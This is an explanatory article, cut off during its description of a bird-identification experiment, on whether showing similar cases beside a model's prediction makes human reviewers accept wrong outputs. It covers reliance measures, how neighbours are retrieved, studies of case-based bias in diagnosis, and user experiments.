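# Do example-based explanations make human reviewers over-trust wrong model outputs?

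## What is an example-based explanation, and how is over-trust measured?

An example-based explanation is one or more concrete cases that a system shows beside a prediction to justify or illustrate it. For example, a radiologist might be leaning towards reading a small lung nodule on a chest scan as a harmless scar when a model diagnoses it as malignant. Below the diagnosis, the software shows two older scans from the hospital's archive, both with nodules of similar size and outline that biopsies confirmed as cancer. These scans make the diagnosis easier to believe, which helps if the nodule is malignant, but may lead the radiologist to accept a wrong diagnosis if it is a scar.

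Designers still have reasons to show cases. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the methods, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out that people use examples in everyday life to understand things and to argue for them, and that a real training case is plausible by definition, while an artificially generated one may not be. The main alternative is a feature-based explanation, which marks the parts or attributes of the input that drove the prediction, for instance with a heatmap over part of the lung. Examples are also useful outside medicine, as when a house seller checks a predicted price against similar houses nearby. But Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparables XAI* that when the example differs from the current case in many features, and by large amounts, a user cannot easily work out how much the answer should change.

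### Kinds of example

The two older scans are retrieved neighbours, meaning stored cases that a distance measure ranks as closest to the case under review. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, defines a similar example by its features alone, so the model's prediction for it may differ from the prediction for the current case. An open search of the archive could have returned one cancer and one scar.

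A designer can rule that out by searching only among cases of the predicted class. Every result is then an agreeing example, one whose recorded label matches the model's prediction for the current case. Poché and colleagues give a reason to filter this way, which is that similar cases should make the user comfortable with the model's decision, and a neighbour for which the model predicts something else is confusing. But if the model had called the same nodule "benign", the same search rule would have returned two benign nodules. The examples' agreement with the prediction is therefore no evidence that it is right, although a poor resemblance to the current case may still be a warning.

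A prototype is an example shown to represent a whole class. Jin and colleagues require such a typical example to share the current case's prediction, but not necessarily its features. The radiologist would see a textbook malignant nodule, perhaps quite unlike the one on the screen, and might see the same picture again for the next patient with the same prediction. That can help a newcomer learn the class, but it provides little information about the current patient's nodule.

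Another kind of example is the counterfactual, which has similar features but a different prediction, such as a similar nodule that the model predicts is "benign". Poché and colleagues also describe semi-factuals, which differ as much as possible from the current case but have the same prediction, and influential instances, the training cases that most affected the model.

Content-based image retrieval (CBIR) searches an archive by the content of an image and returns similar images, usually with known diagnoses. It needs no prediction, so a radiologist can submit an image of a nodule and get back six old scans, four of cancers and two of scars, with no model diagnosis to accept or reject. Four cancers out of six is still close to a recommendation, and following it can lead the radiologist to make a mistake. If the software also shows a prediction, the same search results become an example-based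 explanation.

What the software shows with each example matters as much as how it found the example. If it shows only the image, the radiologist has to judge the resemblance and supply the diagnosis. It may add the true label, here the biopsy result, which is evidence about how such nodules turned out. Or it may add the model's own prediction for the old scan, which is evidence only about the model. Matching predictions mean that the model treats the two scans alike, but it may be wrong about both. Showing both the label and the prediction reveals the model's past errors on similar nodules, such as a scar that it predicted was malignant. A caption that reads only "malignant" is ambiguous, and a hurried reader can easily mistake a prediction for a biopsy result.

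### Trust, reliance and calibration

"Over-trust" suggests an attitude, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire that asks people to rate how much they trust the system, say from 1 to 7. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most papers evaluating AI explanations concentrate on understanding, trust and performance.

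*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but conclude that a particular piece of advice is wrong.

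People's ratings of a system can differ widely from how much they follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot and gave them the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer on all four opening questions. These students later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had switched to its answer on the fifth question. Some of this switching was probably chance, which the researchers estimated at about 40% on average because they had picked a question on which each student was unsure. The chatbot was also right on the fifth question for roughly half the participants, so the 61% measures reliance, not over-reliance. That is still a lot of switching to a source rated so poorly. Ratings are somewhat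 related to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on a system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. Stated reliance thus accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, too little for a questionnaire to replace measuring the behaviour itself.

Studies of over-trust are therefore better off measuring over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting the output when it is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not, but warns that the term has no settled meaning in the literature. Over-reliance can occur only in wrong-advice cases, where the model's prediction is incorrect.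 In an experiment without such cases, participants who accept the model's output more often are just giving more correct answers.

Automation bias, one possible cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to follow automated advice against contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgment. A radiologist who correctly recognises a scar but changes the answer to "malignant" after seeing the model's output fits this description. A colleague who already thought "malignant" before seeing the same wrong output also accepts it, but shows no sign of having overridden their own judgment. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) therefore ties automation bias to the sequence in which a person is right, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong. Even this sequence does not prove bias in any single case, because someone who knows that the model is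 usually more accurate may defer to it for good reason and still be wrong this time.

Calibration concerns confidence: how closely a reviewer's confidence matches how often the reviewer is right. A well-calibrated radiologist who reports being 90% sure is right on about nine such scans in ten. Advice can damage calibration while leaving accuracy almost alone. On the fifth question in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students' average confidence went from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, and their accuracy from 51% to 47%. (Some authors also speak of calibrated trust, by which they mean trust that matches the system's abilities. That is a different quantity.)

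### Asking twice: the judge-advisor design

In the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on advice between people, a person (the "judge") decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again. The first decision is needed to tell whether the advice did any harm, because a radiologist who accepts a model's wrong diagnosis of "malignant" may have thought so from the start.

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table lists them with the names that Schemmer and colleagues use. Its last column uses an invented example in which a reader reviews 100 scans, each with two possible diagnoses. The model is right on 80 of them. Without the model's advice, the reader is right on 60 of those 80 and on 12 of the other 20.

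| First decision | Model's advice | Final decision | Outcome | Scans out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | left out | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | left out | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | 6 |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 14 |
| right | wrong | wrong | incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 6 |
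| right | right | wrong | left out | 0 |
| right | right | right | left out | 60 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the first decision and the advice coincide. If all three answers are the same, nobody can say whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment. If the person starts out in agreement with the model and then moves to a different answer, "reliance" is hardly the word for it. From the remaining four they build two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the right answer:

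$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}} = \frac{14}{14 + 6} = 70\%$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept the right answer:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{incorrect AI reliance}} = \frac{6}{6 + 6} = 50\%$$

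Higher is better on both measures. A low RSR indicates over-reliance in the narrow sense, in which the reader abandons a correct judgment after seeing wrong advice. The simpler definition, accepting a wrong output, also includes the 8 scans on which the reader and the model made the same mistake. By that definition, the reader over-relied on 14 of the 20 wrong-advice cases. The two definitions give quite different figures for the same reader, so a reported rate of over-reliance means little unless the author states which cases it includes.

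### What overall accuracy hides

The invented reader gets 72 scans right alone and 80 with the model. But on the scans where the model is wrong, the reader goes from 12 right to 6, giving up half of the correct answers that the model contradicted. Overall accuracy doesn't show this loss because the reader corrects 14 answers on the other scans.

Suppose a second reader of equal skill sees the same predictions without examples and changes answers less often. This reader corrects 10 of the 20 initial errors and abandons 2 of the 12 correct answers. Accuracy is again 80%. If the two readers represented the two arms of a trial, the examples would have tripled the number of correct answers abandoned because of wrong advice, but accuracy would be the same in both arms.

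Accuracy also depends on how often the model errs in the study. Schemmer and colleagues asked each person to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, although its overall accuracy was 86%. This makes sense because wrong-advice cases are otherwise scarce, but it can make helpful software look harmful. If the model erred on half of the first invented reader's scans, with skill, RAIR and RSR unchanged, the advice would lower the reader's accuracy from 67.5% to about 61%. RAIR and RSR do not shift with the mix of cases, but they rest on few observations. With eight wrong-advice reviews per person and unaided accuracy a little above one half, each participant supplies perhaps four or five chances to measure RSR.

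A stricter test is whether person and model together are more accurate than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this result. The invented reader fails because 80% only matches the model's accuracy alone. Passing would not rule out over-reliance. If the reader had corrected 18 of the 20 initial errors and still dropped 6 correct answers, final accuracy would be 84%, better than either alone, but RSR would still be 50%. Campagner and colleagues show formally, and with seven clinical case studies, that such gains can persist despite automation bias if human and model tend to err on different cases.

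Other measures have similar blind spots. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. The invented reader switches in 20 of 32 disagreements, but this figure combines 14 good switches with 6 bad ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) defines an odds ratio for automation bias that compares the odds of abandoning a correct answer after wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, both counted over all cases. A value above 1 indicates harm. The invented reader abandons six correct answers and keeps six, so the ratio is 1. A reader can therefore abandon half of their correct answers after wrong advice and still get a neutral score, which is a good reason to report RSR alongside the ratio.

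Experiments increasingly record people's decisions both before and after they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them did this. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. The newer *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studies advice from several AI systems at once, also reports RAIR and RSR, over 50 prediction tasks per person, along with accuracy on the cases of initial disagreement. Raees and Papangelis note as limits that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants and that the measures suit tasks with a fixed correct answer better than open-ended ones. Asking for a decision before the advice can also make the task less realistic, since a radiologist whose software displays the diagnosis as soon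 as the scan opens never commits to a first answer. People who have put an answer down may also defend it more than they otherwise would.

### What each comparison can show

RAIR and RSR measure how people respond to advice, but neither shows on its own what the examples contributed. The invented reader might have abandoned the same six correct answers after seeing only the word "malignant". To find out, a researcher needs a comparison group, and the choice of group determines which claim the study can support.

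A comparison with no AI shows whether people do better or worse with the prediction and examples together than they do alone. A hospital wants to know this before it buys the software. But if unaided readers miss fewer of the scars, the prediction may be at fault, and removing the examples might change nothing. The first decision in a judge-advisor design allows the same kind of comparison within one person, because the person makes it before seeing the AI's advice.

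Comparing examples only with another type of explanation, such as a heatmap, shows which type leads to more over-trust, but not whether either type increases it. Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong outputs with no explanation, 50% with similar scans, and 60% with heatmaps. Both types do harm, but researchers can't find this out without testing a group that sees no explanation.

Isolating the effect of examples requires a prediction-only arm, a group that sees the model's prediction without any explanation. Researchers randomly assign participants to see the examples or not, and give both groups the same cases and the same predictions, some right and some wrong. Any systematic difference between the groups on cases where the model is wrong then comes from the examples. Casolin and colleagues used this design with 274 participants, comparing a prediction-only arm with feature-based explanations,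 examples, and the two combined.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the same logic with plain-language explanations. Adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the model's advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people catch errors. The result does not rule out harm either, because the confidence interval for the odds of overriding runs from about 30% lower to 20% higher with explanations.

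Even a comparison with a prediction-only arm can't show which aspect of the examples affected readers. Two extra scans with biopsy results add new images and new diagnoses, and probably make the reader look for longer. Any of these could cause a difference between the groups. Separating them requires further arms, such as one with the same scans but no biopsy results, or one in which the search for examples covers all classes instead of only the predicted one.

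## Why could a similar case expose a model's mistake or hide it?

A radiologist can notice that a model's diagnosis is wrong when a retrieved scan's biopsy result contradicts it or the scan plainly shows a different sort of nodule. But a retrieved scan can also make the wrong diagnosis look well supported. Which of these happens depends largely on how the software finds the scan, since the usual method relies on the same network that made the prediction.

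### How software finds a similar case

An image classifier is a neural network that processes an image in layers. The last layer outputs the prediction, and the layer before it outputs a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. The software stores this vector for every scan in the archive. For a new scan, it computes the vector and displays the few archived scans whose vectors are nearest to it.

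Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, built several systems of this kind for chest X-rays. The basic version turns each X-ray into 1,024 numbers. They trained the network only to separate X-rays that show a condition from X-rays that do not, so the distances are a by-product of learning to classify. To rank the archive they used Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. Other systems use cosine distance, which compares only the directions in which two vectors point:

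$$d_{\text{Euclidean}}(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}\qquad\qquad d_{\text{cosine}}(a,b)=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The choice of distance measure can change which stored case ranks first. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the new scan is (1, 1), stored scan A is (3, 3) and stored scan B is (1.5, 0.5). B ranks first by Euclidean distance (0.71, compared with 2.83 for A), but A ranks first by cosine distance (0, compared with 0.11 for B).

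The designer also has to decide when the search stops. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explaining predictions by cases, lists three rules. The software can report every case within a fixed distance, collect a fixed number of cases whatever their labels, or search until it has a fixed number of cases with one particular label. If that label is the predicted one, the last rule guarantees examples that agree with the prediction, however distant they are.

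### Why the neighbours often repeat the mistake

Suppose the radiologist is examining a nodule that is actually a scar, but its outline is so ragged that the network gives it a vector typical of cancers. The last layer then outputs "malignant". The search uses the same vector, so the nearest stored scans show ragged cancers confirmed by biopsy. The radiologist sees a diagnosis and two confirmed cases that support it, but the same error led to both the diagnosis and the choice of cases.

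The link is tight because the last layer of a typical classifier does very little. It multiplies the vector $v(x)$ by a set of weights $w$ and adds a constant to get a score $s(x)$, which it converts into a probability. For any two scans $x$ and $y$,

$$|s(x)-s(y)|\le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v(x)-v(y)\rVert .$$

The closer two vectors are in Euclidean distance, the closer their scores must be. The model therefore makes nearly the same prediction for a scan and its closest neighbours, whether or not that prediction is right.

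This inequality applies only to the model's predictions for the neighbours, while the radiologist sees their biopsy results. But training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded diagnoses for most training cases. So most stored scans that the model classifies as malignant are cancers, and a scar whose vector falls among theirs will have cancers for neighbours.

Similar cases can expose a mistake when a scar lands near the border between the two classes, where the stored scans are a mixture, close to old scars on which the model made the same error, or far from every stored scan. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of explanation methods for microscope images of tissue, treat inconsistent labels among the nearest cases as a sign of an ambiguous case. If no training case is close, they treat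 the slide as unlike anything in the training data, and they recommend a "trust score" based on the distances to labelled cases. The thresholds for these distances, they add, need separate calibration for each institution and scanner. Neither warning sign appears when a scar lands deep among the cancers, because its nearest cases are close and consistently labelled as cancer.

### What agreement is worth

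Suppose a model is right on 85% of scans, and the biopsy results of similar cases agree with its prediction on 95% of the scans it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong. These rates are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own. For 2,000 scans, they give the following counts.

| | Neighbours agree | Neighbours disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 1,615 | 85 | 1,700 |
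| Prediction wrong | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 1,825 | 175 | 2,000 |

The chance that the model is right, given what the neighbours show, is then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.85\times 0.95}{0.85\times 0.95+0.15\times 0.70}\approx 88\%$$

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{0.85\times 0.05}{0.85\times 0.05+0.15\times 0.30}\approx 49\%$$

The neighbours' agreement with a prediction raises the chance that it is correct by only about three percentage points, because they also agree with most of the wrong predictions, while their disagreement lowers it by 36 points.

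Now suppose that instead of the neighbours there is a second radiologist who is also right 85% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If there are only two possible diagnoses, agreement between this colleague and the model raises the chance that the model is right to about 97%. If three such colleagues all agreed with the model, the chance would rise to 99.9%. Three retrieved scans, however, have almost the same vector, so the second and third may add next to nothing to the 88%, and a reader who counts them as separate opinions will be far too confident.

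If the independent colleague disagreed with the model, the model would have a 50% chance of being right, almost the same as if the neighbours disagreed. But the colleague would disagree on 255 of the model's 300 mistakes, and the neighbours on only 90.

If the radiologist reversed every prediction that the neighbours contradicted, they would correct 90 diagnoses but introduce 85 new errors. The gain therefore has to come from re-examining those 175 scans.

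If the software searches only among cases of the predicted class, the similar case's label matches the prediction on all 2,000 scans, so a match leaves the chance that the model is right at 85%. The only warning of a mistake is then a visible difference between the scan and the similar case, and the reader has to notice it and know whether it matters for the diagnosis.

### Similar to the model, to the eye and in disease

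*Respects for Similarity* quotes the psychologists Murphy and Medin, who argued that there is "no unique answer to the question of how similar" two objects are, because the weight people give to a feature changes with the context and the task. For example, two chest X-rays may match in the patients' build and posture, which affect most of the image, but differ in the small region that determines the diagnosis.

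Silva and colleagues give an example with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Their lead radiologist ranked ten stored X-rays by how similar they were to the test image in disease and severity, and the one that looked most like it overall came last. A reader who saw that X-ray beside a prediction might well find the match convincing.

To test how closely software can match a radiologist's idea of similarity, the lead radiologist ranked ten stored X-rays against each of ten test images for effusion and five for possible pneumonia. Two other radiologists also ranked each set. A method that compares pixel statistics directly, without a trained classifier, came last for both conditions. The best method produced heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced the classifier, trained a second network on them, and measured distances between that network's vectors. Its rankings differed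 from the lead radiologist's by about as much as the other radiologists' did.

The scores slightly overstate how well the methods did. A ranking identical to the lead radiologist's scores 1, but with the weights that Silva and colleagues used, ten images in random order would score about 0.70 on average. For pneumonia, the best method scored above 0.88 on all but one of the five test images. There were also only fifteen test images in total, and a third type of network that did well on effusion did worse than the basic classifier on pneumonia.

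Focusing the search with heatmaps has a drawback for someone checking the model, because the heatmaps come from that same model. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such maps capture only correlations and may highlight a confounder, something that merely tends to accompany the disease. If the model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, the search could match cases on that same part. The matched cases would then reflect more accurately how the model works, but be even less useful as a second opinion.

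Because the two kinds of similarity can differ, neighbours that match in irrelevant ways may lend support to a wrong prediction, while neighbours that match in the relevant way but look quite different may lead a reader to reject a correct one. Labels can also cause problems. The lead radiologist judged several X-rays to be possible pneumonia, although the database had labelled them "no pneumonia" based on written reports.

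### How a remembered case sways a diagnosis

Long before software showed people similar cases, psychologists studied how the similar cases doctors remember influence them, starting from exemplar theory. Young (2009), in *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features*, describes this as the idea that people classify a new thing by quickly and unconsciously matching it to a particular earlier one. They remember the earlier case whole, including details irrelevant to its category.

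Matching a case to one seen before often helps. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (1988), Norman, Brooks and colleagues showed general practitioners slides of skin disorders and tested them at least four weeks later on a mix of old and new slides. The doctors got 31% of the old slides and 46% of the new ones wrong when the cases were typical, and 48% and 60% when they were atypical.

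Those were the same slides, so the doctors may simply have remembered them. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments that used new cases, with residents (doctors in specialist training) and general practitioners. An earlier case helped them more with a new case that resembled it than with a dissimilar case of the same disorder. The earlier case must therefore have done more than bring the name of the disorder to mind, and the multiple-choice format always offered the correct name anyway. The benefit was still there after two weeks, and it was about the same whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or had to argue for alternative diagnoses before choosing.

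The similar cases in those experiments shared a diagnosis, but Hatala and colleagues (1999) tested similar cases with different diagnoses in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*. They taught 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents using electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), each with a short story about the patient. Later they presented new recordings with a different correct diagnosis and a story that resembled an earlier one. The residents' accuracy was 46% without a similar earlier story and 23% with one. The students' accuracy did not change.

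Later experiments used written cases. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), residents first judged whether a given diagnosis was plausible for one patient, then diagnosed other patients with similar symptoms but different diseases. The 18 second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on these look-alike cases and 2.19 on other cases. The 18 first-year residents did better on the look-alikes, scoring 2.03 against 1.42. That is odd, since the earlier diagnosis was wrong for the look-alikes, and it is a reason to be cautious about results from such small groups. Both groups improved on the look-alikes when they went through the findings again systematically. Reading about a disease can also affect diagnosis. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease.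 Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled that disease, against 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they had not read about.

The effect does not always appear. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, followed the 2010 procedure with 117 residents, more than three times as many, and found no significant effect of the earlier case. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, found no significant effect across all 62 of their residents. They also tested how well each resident knew the findings that distinguish similar diseases. The less knowledgeable half gave the earlier, wrong diagnosis on an average of 0.97 of four look-alike cases, compared with 0.61 of four when they had not seen the earlier case, a difference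 that just missed statistical significance. The more knowledgeable half showed no such increase.

A randomised experiment supports the idea that this knowledge protects doctors. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), 91 residents spent up to two hours listing the findings for and against rival diagnoses, then comparing their lists with those of experts. Half of them practised on diseases relevant to a test a week later. The others, who practised on unrelated diseases, scored 0.24 on test cases that resembled an earlier case and 0.41 on the rest. The residents with the relevant practice scored 0.40 on the similar cases and 0.36 on the rest, so the resemblance did not measurably lower their scores.

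A similar case may sway people partly by changing what they notice. In a study by Young, novices learned simplified psychiatric diagnoses, then saw cases that supported two diagnoses equally well. When a patient's age, name, family and job resembled those of an earlier patient, the novices leaned towards the earlier patient's diagnosis, up to a week later. They also became more likely to mention the symptoms that supported it. Likewise, a radiologist who has just looked at two cancers with ragged edges may see a slightly uneven edge as ragged.

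*Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this sort of pull in skin images too. The study analysed about 756,000 judgments from an app on which users, mostly medical students, called skin lesions benign or malignant. The overall error rate was 18.6%, and it rose by up to 4.1 percentage points when the previous lesion had looked moderately similar in malignancy to the current one. Nearly identical and very different lesions did not have this effect, and it faded over the following images.

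None of these experiments involved an AI prediction, and a case in memory differs from a case on a screen. Displayed cases may do less harm, because the radiologist can compare two scans side by side and knows that the software put them there. But a doctor encounters a misleading look-alike only occasionally, whereas retrieval software shows the most similar cases it can find for every patient.

### Should software explain predictions with cases at all?

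The usual argument for showing similar cases is that people, including doctors, already reason from cases. Silva and colleagues describe radiologists who, when unsure, search image collections such as Radiopaedia and compare the pictures with the scan in front of them. Cases also convey what a rule leaves out. Young points out that a feature named in a textbook looks different in each patient, and a learner may need many examples to recognise it.

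Dodge accepts that people naturally reason from cases, but denies that showing them cases explains a model. Full case-based reasoning has four steps: retrieve an old case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit the new problem, and retain the result for later. Showing similar cases covers the first two. The reader has to do the revision, which means working out that this nodule differs from the old ones and that the difference matters.

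Dodge's main objection is that showing similar cases can be an unsound explanation, meaning one that contains something untrue about the model. A nearest-neighbour classifier decides by looking up similar cases, so showing them is sound. Most models work differently. In a 2021 survey of the algorithms used in a large set of machine-learning competitions, nearest-neighbour methods accounted for at most 3.3%. Dodge says that presenting similar cases as the reason for any other model's prediction is "lying to people".

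This objection is strongest for tabular data, where the software may match people on their recorded attributes without using the model. It is weaker when the search uses the model's own vectors, because those vectors determine the prediction. But an error in the patient's vector then also affects which neighbours the search finds. A search based on a separate measure of similarity would give more independent evidence about the patient but explain the model less faithfully.

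A second objection is that distance has no fixed meaning, because a small step may reverse the prediction near the border between two classes but never changes it far from the border. Missing information makes distance even less reliable. Dodge quotes an explanation for an insurance decision that cites a previous customer, Claire, who was 38, had been driving for 18 years, drove 850 miles a month and had one accident in the following year. The explanation doesn't mention alcohol or appetite for risk. If those attributes were in the data, the nearest customer might be somebody else. The method suits chess better, because the position of the pieces leaves out so little.

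Dodge also argues that a few cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, and sometimes contradict it. In an earlier study, Dodge and others explained predictions about whether defendants would reoffend by reporting what had happened to people with identical recorded features. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the outcome that the model predicted. Dodge counts these self-refuting explanations as a defect. They are a poor way to justify a prediction, but they may be the most useful explanations for someone checking it, because a reader learns far more from a contradiction than from agreement. If a designer shows only the cases that agree, reviewers lose this warning that the prediction may be wrong.

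Showing training cases requires access to them and may expose private information, even after names are removed. People also seem to dislike this kind of explanation. Two studies, one of them Dodge's, compared four styles of written explanation, and participants rated the case-based style as the least fair or appropriate. One participant objected that the system had compared the defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. That is a sensible reaction to weak evidence, and it may make someone less inclined to accept a wrong prediction. But fairness ratings do not measure over-reliance, and direct tests with users were rare for a long time. Dodge cites a survey by Keane and Kenny of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, which found fewer than five with adequate user testing.

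## What do experiments on tabular, text and bird-identification tasks show?

Two teams have since tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people made better decisions with similar cases than without any AI, and were not detectably less accurate when the model was wrong. Casolin and colleagues found that people who saw similar cases changed more of their correct answers to match the model's wrong ones than people who saw only its prediction.

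### Similar cases with their true labels

Chen and colleagues split 26 participants between two tasks. Half read short profiles of people in the US, with details such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose one of five professions for each. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The example-based explanation showed the two most similar training cases beside each prediction, with their true labels and the model's predictions for them, so participants could see any errors the model had made on those cases.

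Each participant practised on five cases with feedback and then answered 16 more alone. They then answered the same 16 again in a new order, with the model's prediction shown. Eight of the cases came with examples and eight with a feature-based explanation. For incomes, this explanation was a bar chart of each attribute's weight, and for biographies it was coloured highlighting of important words. The income and biography models were right on 81% and 75% of new cases, respectively, but the researchers chose the 16 so that the model was wrong on six.

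| Average accuracy | Incomes | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone, on the same cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participants with prediction and feature-based explanation | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Participants with prediction and examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With examples, participants were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the model. Copying the true labels of the nearest neighbours can't explain this, because it would have given them 63% accuracy on the income task and 60% on the biography task.

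When the model's advice was wrong, feature-based explanations lowered accuracy compared with working alone. The drop was statistically significant for biographies and marginal for incomes (p = 0.09). With examples, Chen and colleagues detected no drop on either task, though some participants still over-relied on the model. According to the published counts, participants with examples abandoned 14 of the 38 correct first answers that the model contradicted. They offset most of this loss by correcting their first answer in 10 of the 40 cases where both they and the model had been wrong.

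The experiment was small, with thirteen people doing each task and each making eight decisions with examples, for a total of 104 decisions per task. Correct answers on those cases rose from 65 to 74 for incomes, a marginally significant improvement over working alone (p = 0.07), and from 61 to 74 for biographies, a significant one (p = 0.04). Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends instead of the p-values.

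A larger problem for the question of over-trust is the lack of a prediction-only arm. Without one, we can't tell whether the gap of about ten points between examples and feature-based explanations on the income task arose because the examples helped or because the bar charts hurt. The feature-based condition does at least rule out that people improved only because they saw each case again. Nor can we credit an explanation just because people who saw it were more accurate than both the model and people working alone, since people can achieve this without an explanation. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, people who saw only the prediction reached 66.9%, compared with 59.7% when they worked alone and 58.3% for the model.

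### How participants overrode the model

During the stage with AI support, participants thought aloud, and a moderator prompted those who went quiet. Chen and colleagues found three ways people came to reject a prediction.

One reason participants overrode the model was a strong opinion about the answer. A participant who saw a truck driver's profile knew that drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and decided to ignore the model. Participants without a strong opinion looked harder at the explanation, and if they found nothing wrong with it, they usually deferred to the model. Examples seem to interfere less than highlighting with forming an opinion, because a reader can study the current case first and look at the similar ones afterwards. The coloured highlighting was on the biography text, and one participant complained that it made them "think less".

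Participants also drew on what they knew about particular attributes. When they saw a bar chart, they asked whether the weights were sensible, and some rejected a correct prediction over a minor disagreement about one weight. With examples, they asked whether the similar person was really comparable. One participant thought that the difference between an associate's degree (a two-year college qualification) and a bachelor's degree could matter at the person's age. Others reasoned from the differences, for example that someone who resembled a high earner but worked longer hours probably earned a lot too. People could also learn from the examples. One participant worked out from a similar biography that an organisation had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

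People also rejected predictions because the model looked unreliable on similar cases. With examples, most participants noticed when the model had been wrong about the similar people. With feature-based explanations, only a few noticed the closest equivalent warning sign, feature weights that were about equal for and against the prediction.

Because this last route requires little knowledge of the task, Chen and colleagues expect it to be especially useful to novices. The five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. This supports the expectation less than it seems to, because people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have scored 62.5% by always following the model.

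People's comments while deciding are also an imperfect guide to their reasons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of the three routes, and that someone who follows one of them may be rejecting a correct prediction. Participants' preferences didn't show which explanations made them more accurate. Eleven preferred the feature-based explanations, ten preferred the examples and five were undecided, but seven of those who preferred the feature-based explanations had been more accurate with examples.

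### Similar birds without labels

Casolin and colleagues asked people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. Participants answered, saw the model's suggestion, and answered again with their first answer still available. The model was right on seven of the 12. The researchers told participants only that it was about as accurate as an average person at the task.

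One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw shading over the pixels that contributed most to it. A third saw the two nearest neighbours from the training photographs, and the last group saw those neighbours with the shading added. The researchers showed the neighbours without species names or the model's predictions for them, because they wanted the examples to contain no more information than the shading did.

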